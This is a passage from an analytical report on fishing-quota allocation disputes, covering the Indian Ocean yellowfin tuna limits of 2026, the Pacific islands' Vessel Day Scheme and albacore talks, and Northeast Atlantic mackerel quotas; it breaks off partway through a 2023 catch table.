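The first plan, adopted in 2016, required cuts but set no total catch limit and no fixed limit for each member (Mongabay, *Indian Ocean tuna regulator eases yellowfin fishing curbs amid sustainability concerns*, 2026). The cuts depended on a fleet's gear and its catch in one reference year, 2014. Members whose purse seiners had caught more than 5,000 tonnes of yellowfin that year had to reduce those vessels' catch by 15%. Large longline and gillnet fleets had to cut theirs by 10%, and large fleets using other gear by 5%. Fleets below the thresholds could keep growing.

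The members revised the plan in 2018 and 2019 and replaced it in 2021 with limits for individual members. The European Union had proposed a 20% cut for large purse-seine, gillnet and longline fisheries that caught more than 5,000 tonnes in 2014, in rich and poor countries alike. It blamed the overfishing on coastal states' growing fisheries, according to Mongabay's *Watered down plan to save India Ocean yellowfin tuna disappoints conservationists* (2021). The measure members adopted was easier on developing states. Oman said states in its category had to cut 12.5%.

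For a growing fleet, the reference years mattered more than the percentage. In 2023 Oman offered to accept the 12.5% cut if the commission changed the reference years to 2020 to 2022. Oman's *Statement letter to IOTC S27* (2023) shows its catch falling from 71,000 tonnes to 62,125 under this plan, phased in over at most three years.

### Five states outside the 2021 measure

The 2021 measure was meant to hold the catch to about 401,000 tonnes. India, Indonesia, Iran, Oman, Madagascar and Comoros soon announced objections. Indonesia said the measure would harm its small-scale and artisanal fisheries, according to SeafoodSource's *Oman, Indonesia submit official objection to IOTC yellowfin rebuilding plan*. The Global Tuna Alliance, a group of tuna buyers, calculated that if all six states kept fishing at 2019 levels, the 2022 catch could reach 465,214 tonnes, 16% above the agreed total, according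 to SeafoodSource's *Concerns emerge that IOTC yellowfin tuna agreement could flop*.

The five objectors on the list that IOTC (2026) prepared for its members are India, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia. Indonesia and Comoros are not on it.

On the advice of the FAO's lawyers, IOTC treats a state that objects to a new measure as still bound by the previous version. Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia therefore remained under the 2019 plan. India had also objected to the 2019 plan, so it remained under the 2018 plan, which covers only vessels of at least 24 metres and smaller ones that fish outside their own country's EEZ. India has no such vessels, and IOTC's *Allocated catch limits for tropical tuna in 2025* (2025) concludes that no yellowfin limit applies to it in 2026.

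By then, three successive sets of rules applied to the same stock at the same time. The European Union, the Maldives and most other members had limits under the newest set, but India's catch had no limit.

### A larger catch and a better assessment

The reported catch for 2024 was 489,742 tonnes, about 22% above the 2021 total. Yet a new assessment that year found that the stock was neither overfished nor subject to overfishing. The scientists estimated its maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch it can support year after year, at 421,000 tonnes (range 416,000 to 430,000), and advised members not to exceed that yield.

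This result does not fit the expectation that a failed allocation depletes a stock. The official assessment improved even though members had no agreed formula, large fleets opted out, and catches exceeded the agreed total. The ISSF, a foundation that works with tuna companies on sustainability, had introduced its own yellowfin rule for those companies because it thought IOTC was not acting urgently enough. The ISSF repealed that rule in February after reviewing the new advice (ISSF 2026).

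But catches near 490,000 tonnes exceed the estimated sustainable yield by 16%, and the scientists expect sustained catches above that yield to shrink the spawning stock. The estimate is also uncertain. Scientists found an error in the catch rates used for the 2024 assessment. They corrected it and reran the model in 2025, with a similar result, but a full new assessment will not come until 2027. Some members have also made large revisions to their reported catches, and Oman (2025) is re-examining its yellowfin figures for 2014 to 2024. Such revisions can change both the scientists' estimate of the stock and the catch history on which a state bases its claim.

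### The limits of May 2026

At their meeting in the Maldives in May 2026, IOTC's members voted 21 to 1, with 4 abstentions, for Resolution 26/01, which developed from a South African proposal. IPNLF's *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th session* says they reached the deal on the last day. The resolution sets a total allowable catch of 436,867 tonnes for 2027 and 2028 and gives fixed limits to 19 members and Taiwan.

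The table compares the largest of these limits, and Somalia's, with the 2022 limits reported in SeafoodSource's *IOTC publishes 2022 yellowfin tuna catch limits*. "Objected" marks states that had rejected the 2021 measure at the time.

| Member | Limit for 2022 | Limit for 2027 and 2028 | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 73,146 t | 73,078 t | 16.7% |
| Maldives | 47,195 t | 47,195 t | 10.8% |
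| Indonesia | Objected | 45,426 t | 10.4% |
| Iran | Objected | 42,000 t | 9.6% |
| Seychelles | 30,359 t | 39,577 t | 9.1% |
| Sri Lanka | 31,066 t | 33,245 t | 7.6% |
| India | Objected | 25,000 t | 5.7% |
| Oman | Objected | 25,000 t | 5.7% |
| Yemen | 26,262 t | 20,500 t | 4.7% |
| Pakistan | 14,468 t | 14,468 t | 3.3% |
| Somalia | Objected | 5,000 t | 1.1% |

The European Union's limit fell by only 68 tonnes, and those of the Maldives and Pakistan did not change. The new measure carried over these old limits, which were calculated from past catch. Most of the states coming in from outside received round numbers instead: 42,000 tonnes for Iran, 25,000 each for India and Oman, 6,000 each for Comoros, Kenya and Tanzania, and 5,000 each for Somalia and Madagascar. A formula would be unlikely to give three different fisheries exactly the same tonnage, so these limits probably came from bargaining.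 None of them follows from the three criteria the allocation committee agreed on in 2024.

The European limit is 55% larger than that of the Maldives, and Moosa treats the contrast as a defeat for the host country. But the table's division between coastal and distant-water fleets doesn't fully show who controls the vessels. Mongabay reported in 2021 that European companies ultimately controlled the purse seiners of Seychelles and Mauritius. Seychelles' limit rose by more than 9,000 tonnes between 2022 and the new measure, the largest increase of any member with a limit in both, and some of that may benefit companies that also fish under the European quota.

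### Did members raise the total to fit the shares?

The total of 436,867 tonnes looks like a sum of national demands. It exactly equals the 20 individual limits, which add up to 432,867 tonnes, plus 4,000 for everyone else. The figure does not appear in the scientific advice. It is 15,867 tonnes above the best estimate of the sustainable yield and 6,867 above the top of the scientists' range.

Members could have kept the same shares and stayed within the advice by cutting every limit by 3.6%, to a total of 421,000 tonnes. The European Union would have lost about 2,650 tonnes and the Maldives about 1,710. They chose not to, and after the vote they asked the scientists how catches above 421,000 tonnes, including a catch of 436,867, would affect the stock. The answer is due in 2027, the first year the limits apply.

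Xavier Leduc of Europêche gave a similar account, published by FiskerForum, saying that the deal preserved the European quota, allowed "substantial coastal states' fisheries development" and brought important objectors back into the system. If one group keeps its quota and another group's quota grows, the total has to rise unless someone else's quota is cut.

Against this reading, the new total is almost 53,000 tonnes below the catch that fleets reported for 2024, so they would have to catch less to comply. The science had also changed. Of the roughly 36,000 tonnes added to the 2021 total, about 20,000 fall within the scientists' estimate of the sustainable yield, and the other 16,000 exceed it. States with a large part of the catch had also rejected the old total, so it did not bind them. A member could reasonably prefer a total that binds nearly everyone, even one slightly above the scientific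 advice, over a lower total that does not. Several members called the measure a step in the right direction for this reason, according to IOTC's report of the session, while ISSF complained that it did not fully follow the scientific advice.

The members probably did fit the total to the shares, though only by a modest amount. The total exactly matches the sum of the shares, which is strong evidence that they arrived at it this way. The record of the meeting does not show whether a lower total would have lost the vote or brought more objections, so the 16,000 tonnes may have been necessary for agreement or simply a cut that nobody wanted to take.

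The true excess could be larger, because the total counts Oman at its final limit. A note to the table of limits lets Oman move from its current catch to 25,000 tonnes by the end of 2031, and asks it to try to reduce its catch by 20% a year. Suppose Oman starts from the 71,000 tonnes in its 2023 statement:

| Year | Oman's catch | Above its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 56,800 t | 31,800 t |
| 2028 | 45,440 t | 20,440 t |
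| 2029 | 36,352 t | 11,352 t |
| 2030 | 29,082 t | 4,082 t |
| 2031 | 23,265 t | – |

If every other fleet caught exactly the amount allowed for it in the total, the 2027 catch would be about 468,700 tonnes, 11% above the advised level.

### Room for small and future fleets

Ten members, including Australia, Mozambique, South Africa and Thailand, have no limits of their own, and neither do the two cooperating non-members, Liberia and Panama. IOTC's *Resolution 26/01 On Establishing Interim Catch Limits for Yellowfin Tuna* sets aside 4,000 tonnes for all twelve, but that figure is not binding. A state that catches more than 3,000 tonnes in two consecutive years, counting from 2027, gets its own limit. Unless the commission decides otherwise, that limit equals the lowest in the table, currently Japan's 4,003 tonnes.

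With this trigger, the commission doesn't have to divide a few thousand tonnes among a dozen states, and a small fleet can grow without first getting a quota. But the states' combined catch can exceed the amount set aside. Twelve states catching just under 3,000 tonnes each would take almost 36,000 tonnes, nine times that amount. A state could also catch far more than 3,000 tonnes every second year without crossing the threshold twice in a row. If the total catch exceeds the TAC for such reasons, the commission has to review the measure, but no limit tightens automatically.

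A state would gain very little by growing past the trigger, since a fleet that had reached 10,000 tonnes would have to cut its catch to 4,003. The measure also does not specify where those 4,003 tonnes would come from. If one state moved up and the others kept their limits, the individual limits would add up to 436,870 tonnes, three tonnes more than the TAC.

A separate clause preserves the rights under international law of coastal states that catch little or no yellowfin, if they have a "real interest" in the fishery and may want to develop one. The Fish Stocks Agreement uses the same phrase in its test for joining a commission. The clause gives these states no tonnage, so a state that starts fishing later will have to argue for a quota against members that already have theirs.

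The measure also declares that nothing in it may prejudice the future allocation of fishing opportunities. Coastal states needed this clause because some members of the allocation committee were already citing IOTC's interim limits as a reason to keep using past catch. However, the TAC stays in place after 2028 unless members adopt a new one, and any change in the TAC changes all individual limits in proportion. States can cite the clause in the next negotiation, but without a new agreement the European Union will keep about 17% of the total and Somalia about 1%, even if the total changes.

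The individual limits do make enforcement possible. A member that exceeds its limit has the excess deducted from its limit two years later, or 125% of the excess if it overfishes two years running. It can carry over up to 15% of an unused limit and lend quota to another member for a year. ICCAT still cannot enforce limits this way for Atlantic yellowfin, which has no national limits.

### The 15% rule

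Under IOTC's founding agreement, a measure does not bind any member if more than a third of them object to it. Both established fleets and coastal states have used this rule. Eleven members, including the European Union, Korea and Seychelles, objected to a 2023 measure on drifting fish aggregating devices, so it never became binding on anyone.

Resolution 26/01 adds a second test, based on tonnes rather than the number of states. If the objectors' limits add up to at least 15% of the TAC (65,530 tonnes), the measure does not enter into force, and each member stays under whichever older plan binds it. This partly protects members that accept limits from being bound by them while large competitors stay outside.

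Objections to the new measure are weighted by quota, so the states with the largest quotas have the most power to block it. The five states that rejected the 2021 measure hold 102,000 tonnes under the new one, or 23% of the total, and the measure would fail if all five objected again. Without Iran, the other four, including India and Oman, hold 60,000 tonnes, or 13.7%, which is too little to block it. The European Union, with 16.7%, is the only member that could stop the measure alone. The ten members without limits could not stop it even if they all objected, because they hold no tonnage that counts, though ten objections would be enough under the older rule.

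The measure also penalizes states that object to it. Members may not charter vessels to or from an objecting state, may not transfer quota to it, and should avoid exporting to it fishing vessels that target IOTC's species. These penalties hurt most where a state wants to build a fleet with foreign ships, and would barely affect a state that already has a large fleet of its own.

### The objections of 2026

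India explained its July objection in a letter that the commission circulated as IOTC's *Objection de l'Inde aux résolutions CTOI 26/01 et 26/02* (2026). India's limit of 25,000 tonnes was more than 6,000 tonnes below its reported catch for 2024, while most major fishing members had received limits above theirs. India said it could find no transparent or scientific basis for the difference. It repeated its case for protecting small-scale fishers and insisted that the limits must not serve as a precedent.

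The arithmetic makes India's complaint about unequal treatment plausible. If most large fleets may catch more than they did in 2024 while the total falls by 53,000 tonnes, a few states must take nearly all of the cut. India's reduction is about 6,000 tonnes, and Oman's would be 46,000 if it still catches around 71,000. Together they would account for 52,000 tonnes, so the increases and reductions among all the other members would almost cancel out. India's appeal to its small-scale fishers is harder to assess, because a fish caught from a small boat reduces the stock as much as any other, and the 2018 plan that India would return to sets no limit on India's catch.

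Somalia objected two weeks later. In a letter that IOTC (2026) circulated to members, it argues that its EEZ is the richest in yellowfin in the Indian Ocean, that its 5,000-tonne limit bears no relation to the fish living there, and that its artisanal fishers already catch more than that. It attributes the limits to opaque bargaining power and sees the penalties for objecting as punishment for using a treaty right. The argument about the fish in its EEZ is a claim based on zonal attachment, which cannot yet be tested with the commission's data. The charge about bargaining is easier to check, and the round numbers in the table support it.

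Japan replied in a letter that IOTC (2026) circulated in August. It accepted that members have a right to object, but argued that they should use it with regard for the effort others had put into a compromise. It warned that objections would discourage compromise in later talks and weaken the commission. Japan has a point about incentives, because a state that wins concessions in the negotiation and then opts out benefits from everyone else's restraint without being bound itself, and the others will be slower to concede next time. But the measure passed by a vote, and the right to object protects a minority from having its share set by the majority. Japan did not address India's or Somalia's specific complaints about their limits.

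Oman shows the incentive problem more clearly than the other two. Its purse-seine fleet grew from none in 2021 to six ships in 2024. The measure gives it a transition to 2031 and allows it to put a second supply vessel, which supports purse seiners at sea, back on the commission's register. According to Leduc, Oman had promised in return to withdraw an earlier objection to the rules on drifting fish aggregating devices. On 22 November, Oman Observer's *Oman seeks review of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna catch limits* (2026) reported that the country had invoked a formal objection.

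### Whether the measure took effect

The new limits were due to enter into force on 19 September 2026. India's objection extended the period for objections by 60 days, so the limits would instead enter into force on 18 November unless more than a third of the members objected by then (IOTC, 2026).

India and Somalia have combined limits of 30,000 tonnes, or 6.9% of the total, and Oman brings this to 55,000 tonnes, or 12.6%. Three objectors are well short of a third of the 29 members, and their limits are about 10,500 tonnes short of the 15% that would stop the measure. With only these objections, Resolution 26/01 took effect on 18 November for the other 26 members. A late objection by any one of nine members, even Mauritius with its limit of 10,990 tonnes, would have blocked it.

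The three objections could still cancel the measure's effect on the stock. If India continues to catch about 31,000 tonnes, Oman 71,000 and Somalia 5,000, and everyone else catches their full limit, the total catch would be about 489,000 tonnes, almost exactly what it was in 2024.

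## The Pacific islands: coastal states that divide fishing themselves

Coastal states in the Indian Ocean are still asking distant-water states to credit them with the fish that foreign boats catch in their zones. Eight Pacific island states divide the fishing in their waters without needing distant-water states' consent. These states, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement of 1982, are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. They limit the number of days that purse seiners may fish in their waters, divide the days among themselves and sell them to foreign fleets.

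They have had less success with albacore, a tuna that lives further south. There, they and their neighbours need the consent of the distant-water states, and in December 2026 they had a total catch limit but no agreed shares of it.

### The Vessel Day Scheme

Licences for foreign fishing boats were already a major source of income for the islands. *Follow the leader*, a study for the conservation groups WWF and TRAFFIC (Willock and Cartwright 2006), reports that they provided 34% of Kiribati's government revenue in 1999. The islands had tried to control fishing by capping purse seiners at 205. Owners got around the cap with bigger boats, and some Taiwanese owners re-registered vessels in the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu.

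In December 2007 the members began limiting fishing days instead of boats. The Vessel Day Scheme has four steps:

1. The members set a total number of purse-seine fishing days for all their zones together. In the 2010s this was about 45,000 days a year.
2. They divide the days by a formula. One part depends on how much skipjack and yellowfin tuna each zone contains, and the other on how many days vessels have fished there in recent years. The original formula gave the two parts equal weight.
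3. Each member sells its days to fleets at or above an agreed minimum price. This was 5,000 dollars a day in the early 2010s and 8,000 from 2015.
4. A member can transfer days it doesn't need to another member. This is useful because skipjack move east towards Kiribati in El Niño years and back west afterwards.

Suppose an island's zone has 20% of the fish, but only 10% of past fishing took place there. If the two shares count equally, the island gets 15% of the fishing days, or 6,750, worth $54 million at the minimum price. If only past fishing counted, it would get 4,500 days, worth $36 million.

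Past use therefore matters here too, but the members count it by zone, in effect applying the coastal rule of catch attribution. Every day that a Japanese or Korean vessel has fished in Kiribati's waters adds to Kiribati's claim, not to Japan's or Korea's.

The members report that their revenue from the fishery rose from about 60 million dollars in 2010 to about 500 million a year by the end of the decade. At the minimum price of 8,000 dollars a day, 45,000 days would bring in 360 million, so fleets probably paid more than the minimum for many of them. Rising tuna prices in the early 2010s explain part of the increase, but not all of it, because the minimum stayed the same when tuna prices fell in 2015.

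### Why the fleets paid

Purse seiners had few other places to fish. Willock and Cartwright report that the fleets took about 70% of their catch in the region from inside EEZs, and 90% of that from the zones of the Nauru Agreement's eight members. Those states therefore controlled the waters that supplied about 63% of the region's purse-seine catch. According to the same study, it was widely accepted that the fleets could not operate profitably without access to national waters.

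The members also stopped competing on price. Before the scheme, a fleet that disliked one island's terms could have taken its boats to a neighbour, as Arden could threaten to do in the invented case. Now the neighbour has a limited number of days and the same minimum price. A member can still gain by selling below the minimum. An island with 500 unsold days late in the year could earn 2.5 million dollars by selling them at 5,000 each, but buyers would then expect a discount from every other member. The temptation is weaker because members can transfer spare days to one another and because the limit on the total keeps days scarce.

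Finally, the members needed nobody else's agreement, because the law of the sea already gave them sovereign rights over the fish in their zones. They had defended this position in the 1990s, when states negotiated the treaty for the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC). The islands wanted the commission to divide catches only on the high seas, while the distant-water states opposed any distinction between EEZs and the high seas. The chair of the talks settled the argument by leaving the commission's role in allocation undefined. The treaty lists ten criteria for dividing a total, including historic catch, the needs of small islands and coastal states' "aspirations", but like the Atlantic commission's list, it gives them no weights. WCPFC's *Discussion Paper on Allocation Issues* (2006), written by consultants, reprints the criteria and advises that any allocation by the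 commission must take account of legitimate arrangements in the islands' own zones. It names the forerunner of today's day scheme as one such arrangement.

### Weaknesses of a limit on days

The amount of fish caught in a fishing day can change. If better equipment raises the catch per day by 3% a year, the same 45,000 days will yield 34% more fish after ten years. The scheme partly allows for differences in catch by counting a day by a vessel longer than 80 metres as one and a half days, and a day by one shorter than 50 metres as half. Adjusting for length doesn't account for better sonar, or for the satellite buoys that show a captain how many fish have gathered under a floating device. To hold the catch steady, the members would have to cut the number of days regularly, and they would lose revenue unless the price of a day rose enough to compensate.

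The count of fishing days also has gaps. The scheme does not cover the waters inside Papua New Guinea's and Solomon Islands' archipelagos, and American vessels long fished under a separate treaty. Fleets can also ask for days in a zone to be excluded if they report that they were not fishing.

The members have no authority over the high seas. The commission limits purse-seine days there for most distant-water fleets but exempts vessels that fly the flags of small island states, though foreign companies own some of these vessels. As a partial remedy, from 2010 the islands refused to license any purse seiner to fish in their zones if it also fished in two pockets of high seas that those zones almost enclose. This time the coastal states used access as leverage to control fishing beyond their borders.

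The scheme is easier to defend as a way of sharing income than as conservation. In 2006 Willock and Cartwright found it unclear whether the members' earlier limits had done much for the stocks. Skipjack, the main species, was healthy before the scheme began, so its condition since then doesn't show that the scheme protected it. The islands gained control over who fishes in their zones and most of the price paid for access, though they did not replace the foreign fleets. Papua New Guinea has the ports and infrastructure to support its own industry, but Willock and Cartwright expected Kiribati, Tuvalu and Nauru to go on earning mainly from fees.

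### Albacore: the total comes first

Access to South Pacific albacore is harder to sell. Longliners catch most of it, and according to published WCPFC figures, 47% of their catch came from the high seas in 2025. That share has been between 31% and 53% in every year since 2010. China and Taiwan had the largest catches. A longline fleet that finds an island's terms too expensive can fish on the high seas instead, so the coastal states cannot control the total catch by themselves.

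In July 2025, after nearly two decades of talks, ministers of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA) endorsed a division of albacore fishing among their countries' zones, where they had the authority to decide, according to Scoop's *Milestone Agreement On South Pacific Albacore Allocation Strengthens Regional Tuna Management*. The agency has 17 members, including the eight parties to the Nauru Agreement, Fiji, Samoa, Australia and New Zealand.

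The total comes from a management procedure, a rule agreed in advance that determines how much fishing can take place given the status of the stock (Natadra, Scott and colleagues, 2023, *Developing management procedures for South Pacific albacore*). The commission failed to adopt one in 2024 but did so in the final hours of its December 2025 meeting in Manila. China had wanted a higher limit but gave way to broad support for the stricter rule. In return, it asked that past catch and effort be "a key factor" when members later divided the fishing between EEZs and the high seas, according to Ligaiula, a journalist at the meeting.

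Before the Manila meeting, Okesene (2025), who chaired the coastal states' committee, wrote to the commission asking it to set the split between EEZs and high seas at the meeting, so that members could agree on national allocations during 2026. The commission adopted the rule but did not set the split. Its chair, Josie Tamate of Niue, called the rule "the necessary first step" in an interview with RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster.

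The first run of the rule produced a catch limit of 56,096 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, according to PINA's *Pacific albacore catch limit set at 56,096 tonnes, but allocation unresolved* (2026). The limit covers longline and troll fishing south of 10 degrees South, except in the zones of Tokelau and Tuvalu. Fleets caught roughly 65,000 tonnes in the area in 2024, according to an article reposted by Saving Seafood, so the new limit is about 14% lower. The article also reported that the limit can fall by at most 5% from one three-year period to the next, so the limit for 2030 to 2032 would be at least 53,291 tonnes a year.

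### 75% or 60%?

The commission held its first workshop on albacore shares in Wellington in June 2026. The FFA's members proposed giving 75% of the total to EEZs and 25% to the high seas. To reach this figure, they scored the treaty's ten criteria by whether each favoured coastal states or high-seas fishing, as WCPFC's *Chair's Summary Report* (2026) explains. The scoring gave EEZs about 82%, while their average share of the catch from 2000 to 2024 was about 60%, according to the FFA. The FFA's members called 75% a balance between the two, though it is closer to their own score than to the catch record.

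The table applies each percentage to the new total, along with the split of the 2025 longline catch.

| Basis for the split | EEZs | High seas |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal states' scoring of the criteria | 82% (45,999 t) | 18% (10,097 t) |
| Coastal states' proposal | 75% (42,072 t) | 25% (14,024 t) |
| Average catch, 2000–2024 | 60% (33,658 t) | 40% (22,438 t) |
| Longline catch, 2025 | 53% (29,731 t) | 47% (26,365 t) |

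Longliners caught about 26,600 tonnes on the high seas in 2025 and 30,000 in EEZs, in an area slightly different from the one the limit covers. Under the proposal, the high-seas catch would have to fall by almost half, while the EEZs would have about 12,000 tonnes more quota than vessels caught there that year. The coastal states could catch those fish themselves or sell the right to catch them. They told the workshop that distant-water fleets would still have opportunities through access arrangements. The fleets could thus keep much of their catch by moving into the zones and paying for access, which would extend the day scheme's approach to albacore. They would also face lower catch rates in the zones than on the high seas.

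Several distant-water members objected that the scoring seemed to give the criteria fixed or equal weights, and that some criteria describe states rather than places. The second objection is a good one, because a stretch of ocean has no compliance record, so scoring compliance for "EEZs" or "the high seas" means little. The coastal states replied that the scores only illustrated their reasoning. Sovereign rights, and the territories and islands that catch records leave out, support their case better than the scores do. Wallis and Futuna, a French territory with no commercial fishery, told the workshop that having no catch history did not mean it had waived its rights.

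The distant-water members also argued that the fish migrate and that their fleets' investment produced the catch. Both arguments also appear in the Indian Ocean dispute. Some of these members wanted limits for each member instead of each zone. The choice of years used to measure past catch also matters, because the share of the catch taken in EEZs has declined over the last decade. One member warned that counting catches between 10 and 20 degrees South could reward a recent, unregulated expansion of fishing on the high seas. Earlier limits had applied only further south.

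The members also disagreed about the order of work. The coastal states wanted to settle the split first and then divide each part, while others wanted to see what each member would get before accepting any split. Both preferences make sense. The coastal states have already divided their part among themselves, so once the split was settled they would know roughly how much each of them would get. China or Taiwan would know only that 14,024 tonnes remained for a second dispute, which would also involve islands hoping to fish the high seas.

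The workshop did agree that catch history could not be the only criterion, although it would probably count for more on the high seas. It also agreed that any transfers of quota should be temporary and that the albacore shares should not set a precedent for other tunas. It recommended that the talks use catch data up to the end of 2024 and ignore corrections submitted after April 2026.

A second workshop, online on 22 October, considered a proposal from Taiwan as well as the coastal states' plan (WCPFC, 2026). It also ended without agreed shares. PINA reports that participants expected a solution to combine limits for zones with limits for flag states, and that they recommended phasing it in.

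### The decision in Port Vila

The commission met in Port Vila, Vanuatu, and on 5 December 2026 adopted a measure to put the albacore limit into effect through 2027. According to PINA's *WCPFC23 agrees on new albacore rules* (2026), members committed to staying within the 56,096 tonnes and reporting their catches, but they did not agree on a table of shares. The talks will continue in 2027.

Tamate blamed the requirement for consensus on allocation. She said members were looking at a large amount of catch data, and that island states have less history on the high seas than the distant-water fleets because they fish mostly in their own zones and their industries are still developing. Islands Business' *Climate, geopolitics and island capacity define post-Port Vila* (2026) notes that any single member can block a decision, which puts heavy pressure on small delegations. The veto also protects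 the island states, because the distant-water states cannot impose shares based on past catch.

### Bargaining under a fixed total

Consensus usually favours members that oppose a lower total, but under the albacore rule it favours those that oppose a higher one. The limit now exists without shares, and a member that wants it raised would have to persuade the others. When the Port Vila talks on shares failed, the total did not change. In the Indian Ocean, by contrast, the new yellowfin total was exactly the sum of the amounts members had given one another.

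This makes the shares harder to negotiate. Members cannot satisfy a latecomer by adding tonnes, and each percentage point that moves from the high seas to the EEZs takes 561 tonnes from the high-seas fleets. They are also sharing out a reduction in catch. The southern bluefin commission avoided part of this difficulty because its members already had percentages when they adopted their rule in 2011. Indonesia and South Africa have since negotiated larger shares there, according to WCPFC's *Information Paper on Elements of Allocation Frameworks in other tRFMOs* (2023).

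Agreeing on the total first also changed what each side could trade. China accepted the rule without knowing its share, so it can no longer offer its consent to a limit in exchange for a share. The coastal states gave up leverage too. If they had insisted on settling the split in Manila, they might have won a better split, or the commission might have failed for a second year to adopt a rule. They had reason to accept the rule, because several island fleets depend on albacore and lose money when catch rates fall.

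Without shares, however, the commission will find it as hard to hold members responsible for any excess catch as ICCAT does with Atlantic yellowfin. If the extra fishing harms the stock, the rule should eventually lower the total for everyone, including states that held back. The cut-off for catch data does remove one reason to overfish, since catches in 2027 will not count towards shares as long as it holds. But if the talks last for years, members whose catches have grown will probably ask for newer figures.

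The commission also has to know how much fleets have caught. Bubba Cook of the campaign group Sharks Pacific estimates that fishing vessels transfer 25–30% of South Pacific albacore and bigeye to carrier ships on the high seas, where independent monitoring is much weaker than in the purse-seine fishery. In Islands Business' *High seas transshipment reform key to tuna quotas* (2026), he warns that under-reporting there could undermine any future shares. The journalist Carver reports that China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea use such transfers frequently and argue that landing the fish in port is impracticable. The commission monitors albacore catches north of 10 degrees South but does not count them against the 56,096-tonne limit, so a fleet could move north and keep fishing without using any of it.

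## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: a new entrant among rich states

The dispute over Northeast Atlantic mackerel began among rich neighbours after the fish moved, unlike the Pacific and Indian Ocean disputes, in which poorer coastal states challenged richer distant-water fleets. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen 2026) lists six coastal states that claim the stock: the European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia also fishes it. Greenland was once a Danish colony, but it recorded no catch until 2011, after the others had been quarrelling for years. The case is therefore a fairly good test of whether such disputes can arise without poverty or a colonial past.

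### How Iceland became a mackerel state

Mackerel spawn in spring, mostly in the Bay of Biscay and off Ireland and Britain, and swim north to feed in summer. From about 2007, large numbers fed as far west as Iceland. The table gives catches in thousands of tonnes. The figures come from *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), the yearly advice of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which assesses the stock.

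| Fleet | 2006 | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain | 285 | 319 | 369 | 590 | 383 |
| Norway | 122 | 122 | 208 | 278 | 250 |
| Russia | 34 | 33 | 74 | 116 | 85 |
| Faroe Islands | 12 | 11 | 122 | 150 | 72 |
| Iceland | 4 | 112 | 159 | 173 | 90 |
| Greenland | 0 | 0 | under 1 | 79 | 15 |

In 2006 the EU, which then included Britain, took 58% of the mackerel catch, Norway took 25%, and Iceland took less than 1%. In 2008 Iceland took 18%, under quotas it had set for itself. The established fleets also caught more, and by 2014 the total catch was almost three times that of 2006.

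### Where does a mackerel live?

The EU and Norway based their claims on catch history. Their fleets had fished mackerel for decades, and they saw no reason why a state that had just started fishing it should receive a large share. Iceland answered that the fish were now in its EEZ, where it had sovereign rights. It added that the mackerel arrived thin, ate food that other fish there could have eaten, and left much heavier.

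Iceland's case was a form of zonal attachment, or sharing by where the fish live. That is hard to measure for a species that migrates. Suppose a fifth of the stock spends four months of the year in Iceland's waters and the other eight elsewhere. Four reasonable measures give four different shares:

- where the fish are in summer: 20%
- where they gain weight, if three-quarters of their growth happens in those four months: 15%
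- where they are on average over the year: 7%
- where they spawn: 0%

ICES uses both a summer survey of the northern seas and a count of eggs in the spawning areas to estimate the size of the stock, but a delegation that wanted evidence of zonal attachment could pick whichever survey suited it. A share based on zonal attachment also depends on where the fish are, which can change again, so a state that gains quota when the fish arrive should lose it when they leave.

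None of these arguments depends on a state's income, but wealth did affect how Iceland could press its claim. It had boats, ports and processing plants, so it could start fishing in its own waters without anyone's consent. Somalia makes a similar argument about yellowfin tuna but has few large vessels to fish with. Unlike the newcomer in the economists' new member problem, Iceland also did not have to join anything to reach the fish.

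### Sanctions and the agreement of 2014

The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) manages only international waters, where fleets took 14% of the catch in 2024. The coastal states divide the rest among themselves, and none can outvote another. Their talks failed year after year. The Faroe Islands had earlier shared the stock by agreement with the EU and Norway, but they also set their own quota. Their catch rose from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011.

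In 2012 the EU adopted a law that let it restrict imports from countries that overfished a shared stock. It threatened Iceland with these sanctions but imposed them only on the Faroe Islands, in August 2013, over a parallel dispute about herring. The ban also covered Faroese mackerel. Denmark, an EU member, challenged it at the World Trade Organization on behalf of the Faroes, and the EU lifted the ban a year later. Meanwhile the mackerel talks continued, and The Nordic Page's *Norway and the EU agree to continue talks in the mackerel negotiations* (2013) reported a November meeting between Norway's fisheries minister and the EU's commissioner.

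In March 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands signed a five-year agreement without Iceland. The EU received 49.3% of the total, Norway 22.5% and the Faroes 12.6%, which left 15.6% for Iceland, Greenland and Russia. The sanctions may have made the Faroes more willing to sign, but they did not return the Faroese share to its 2006 level of about 2% of the catch.

The three also set a total of 1.24 million tonnes for 2014, 23% above the top of ICES's range, and reserved about 193,000 tonnes of it for the others. IceNews' *Iceland sets mackerel quota* (2014) reported that Iceland alone then set itself a quota of about 147,500 tonnes. Iceland, Greenland and Russia caught 368,000 tonnes that year, nearly twice the amount reserved for them.

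### Britain leaves the European Union

The three signatories extended their agreement to the end of 2020 and then let it lapse. Britain left the EU's fisheries regime at the same time and became a coastal state with its own delegation. This split the largest historic share between two parties and gave Britain control over waters where Norwegian and Faroese boats had been catching much of their mackerel.

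Those boats lost access to British waters in 2021. The catch in and around the North Sea fell from 457,000 tonnes to 223,000, while the catch in the northern waters between Norway and Greenland rose from 357,000 to 663,000. The claims moved further apart when Norway raised its own from 22.5% of the total to 35% and the Faroes raised theirs from 12.6% to 19.6%. Norway, an established state, defended its increase with the newcomer's argument, pointing to the amount of mackerel in its own waters.

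### Quotas that add up to 152%

For 2023 the coastal states accepted the scientists' figure of 782,066 tonnes as the total. Then each set its own quota. With fish carried over from the year before, the quotas came to 1,188,265 tonnes:

1,188,265 ÷ 782,066 = 152%

The fleets did not catch all of it. The next table shows each fleet's catch as a percentage of the total that the coastal states had accepted.

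| Fleet | Catch in 2023 | Percentage of the accepted total |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 216,635 t | 28% |
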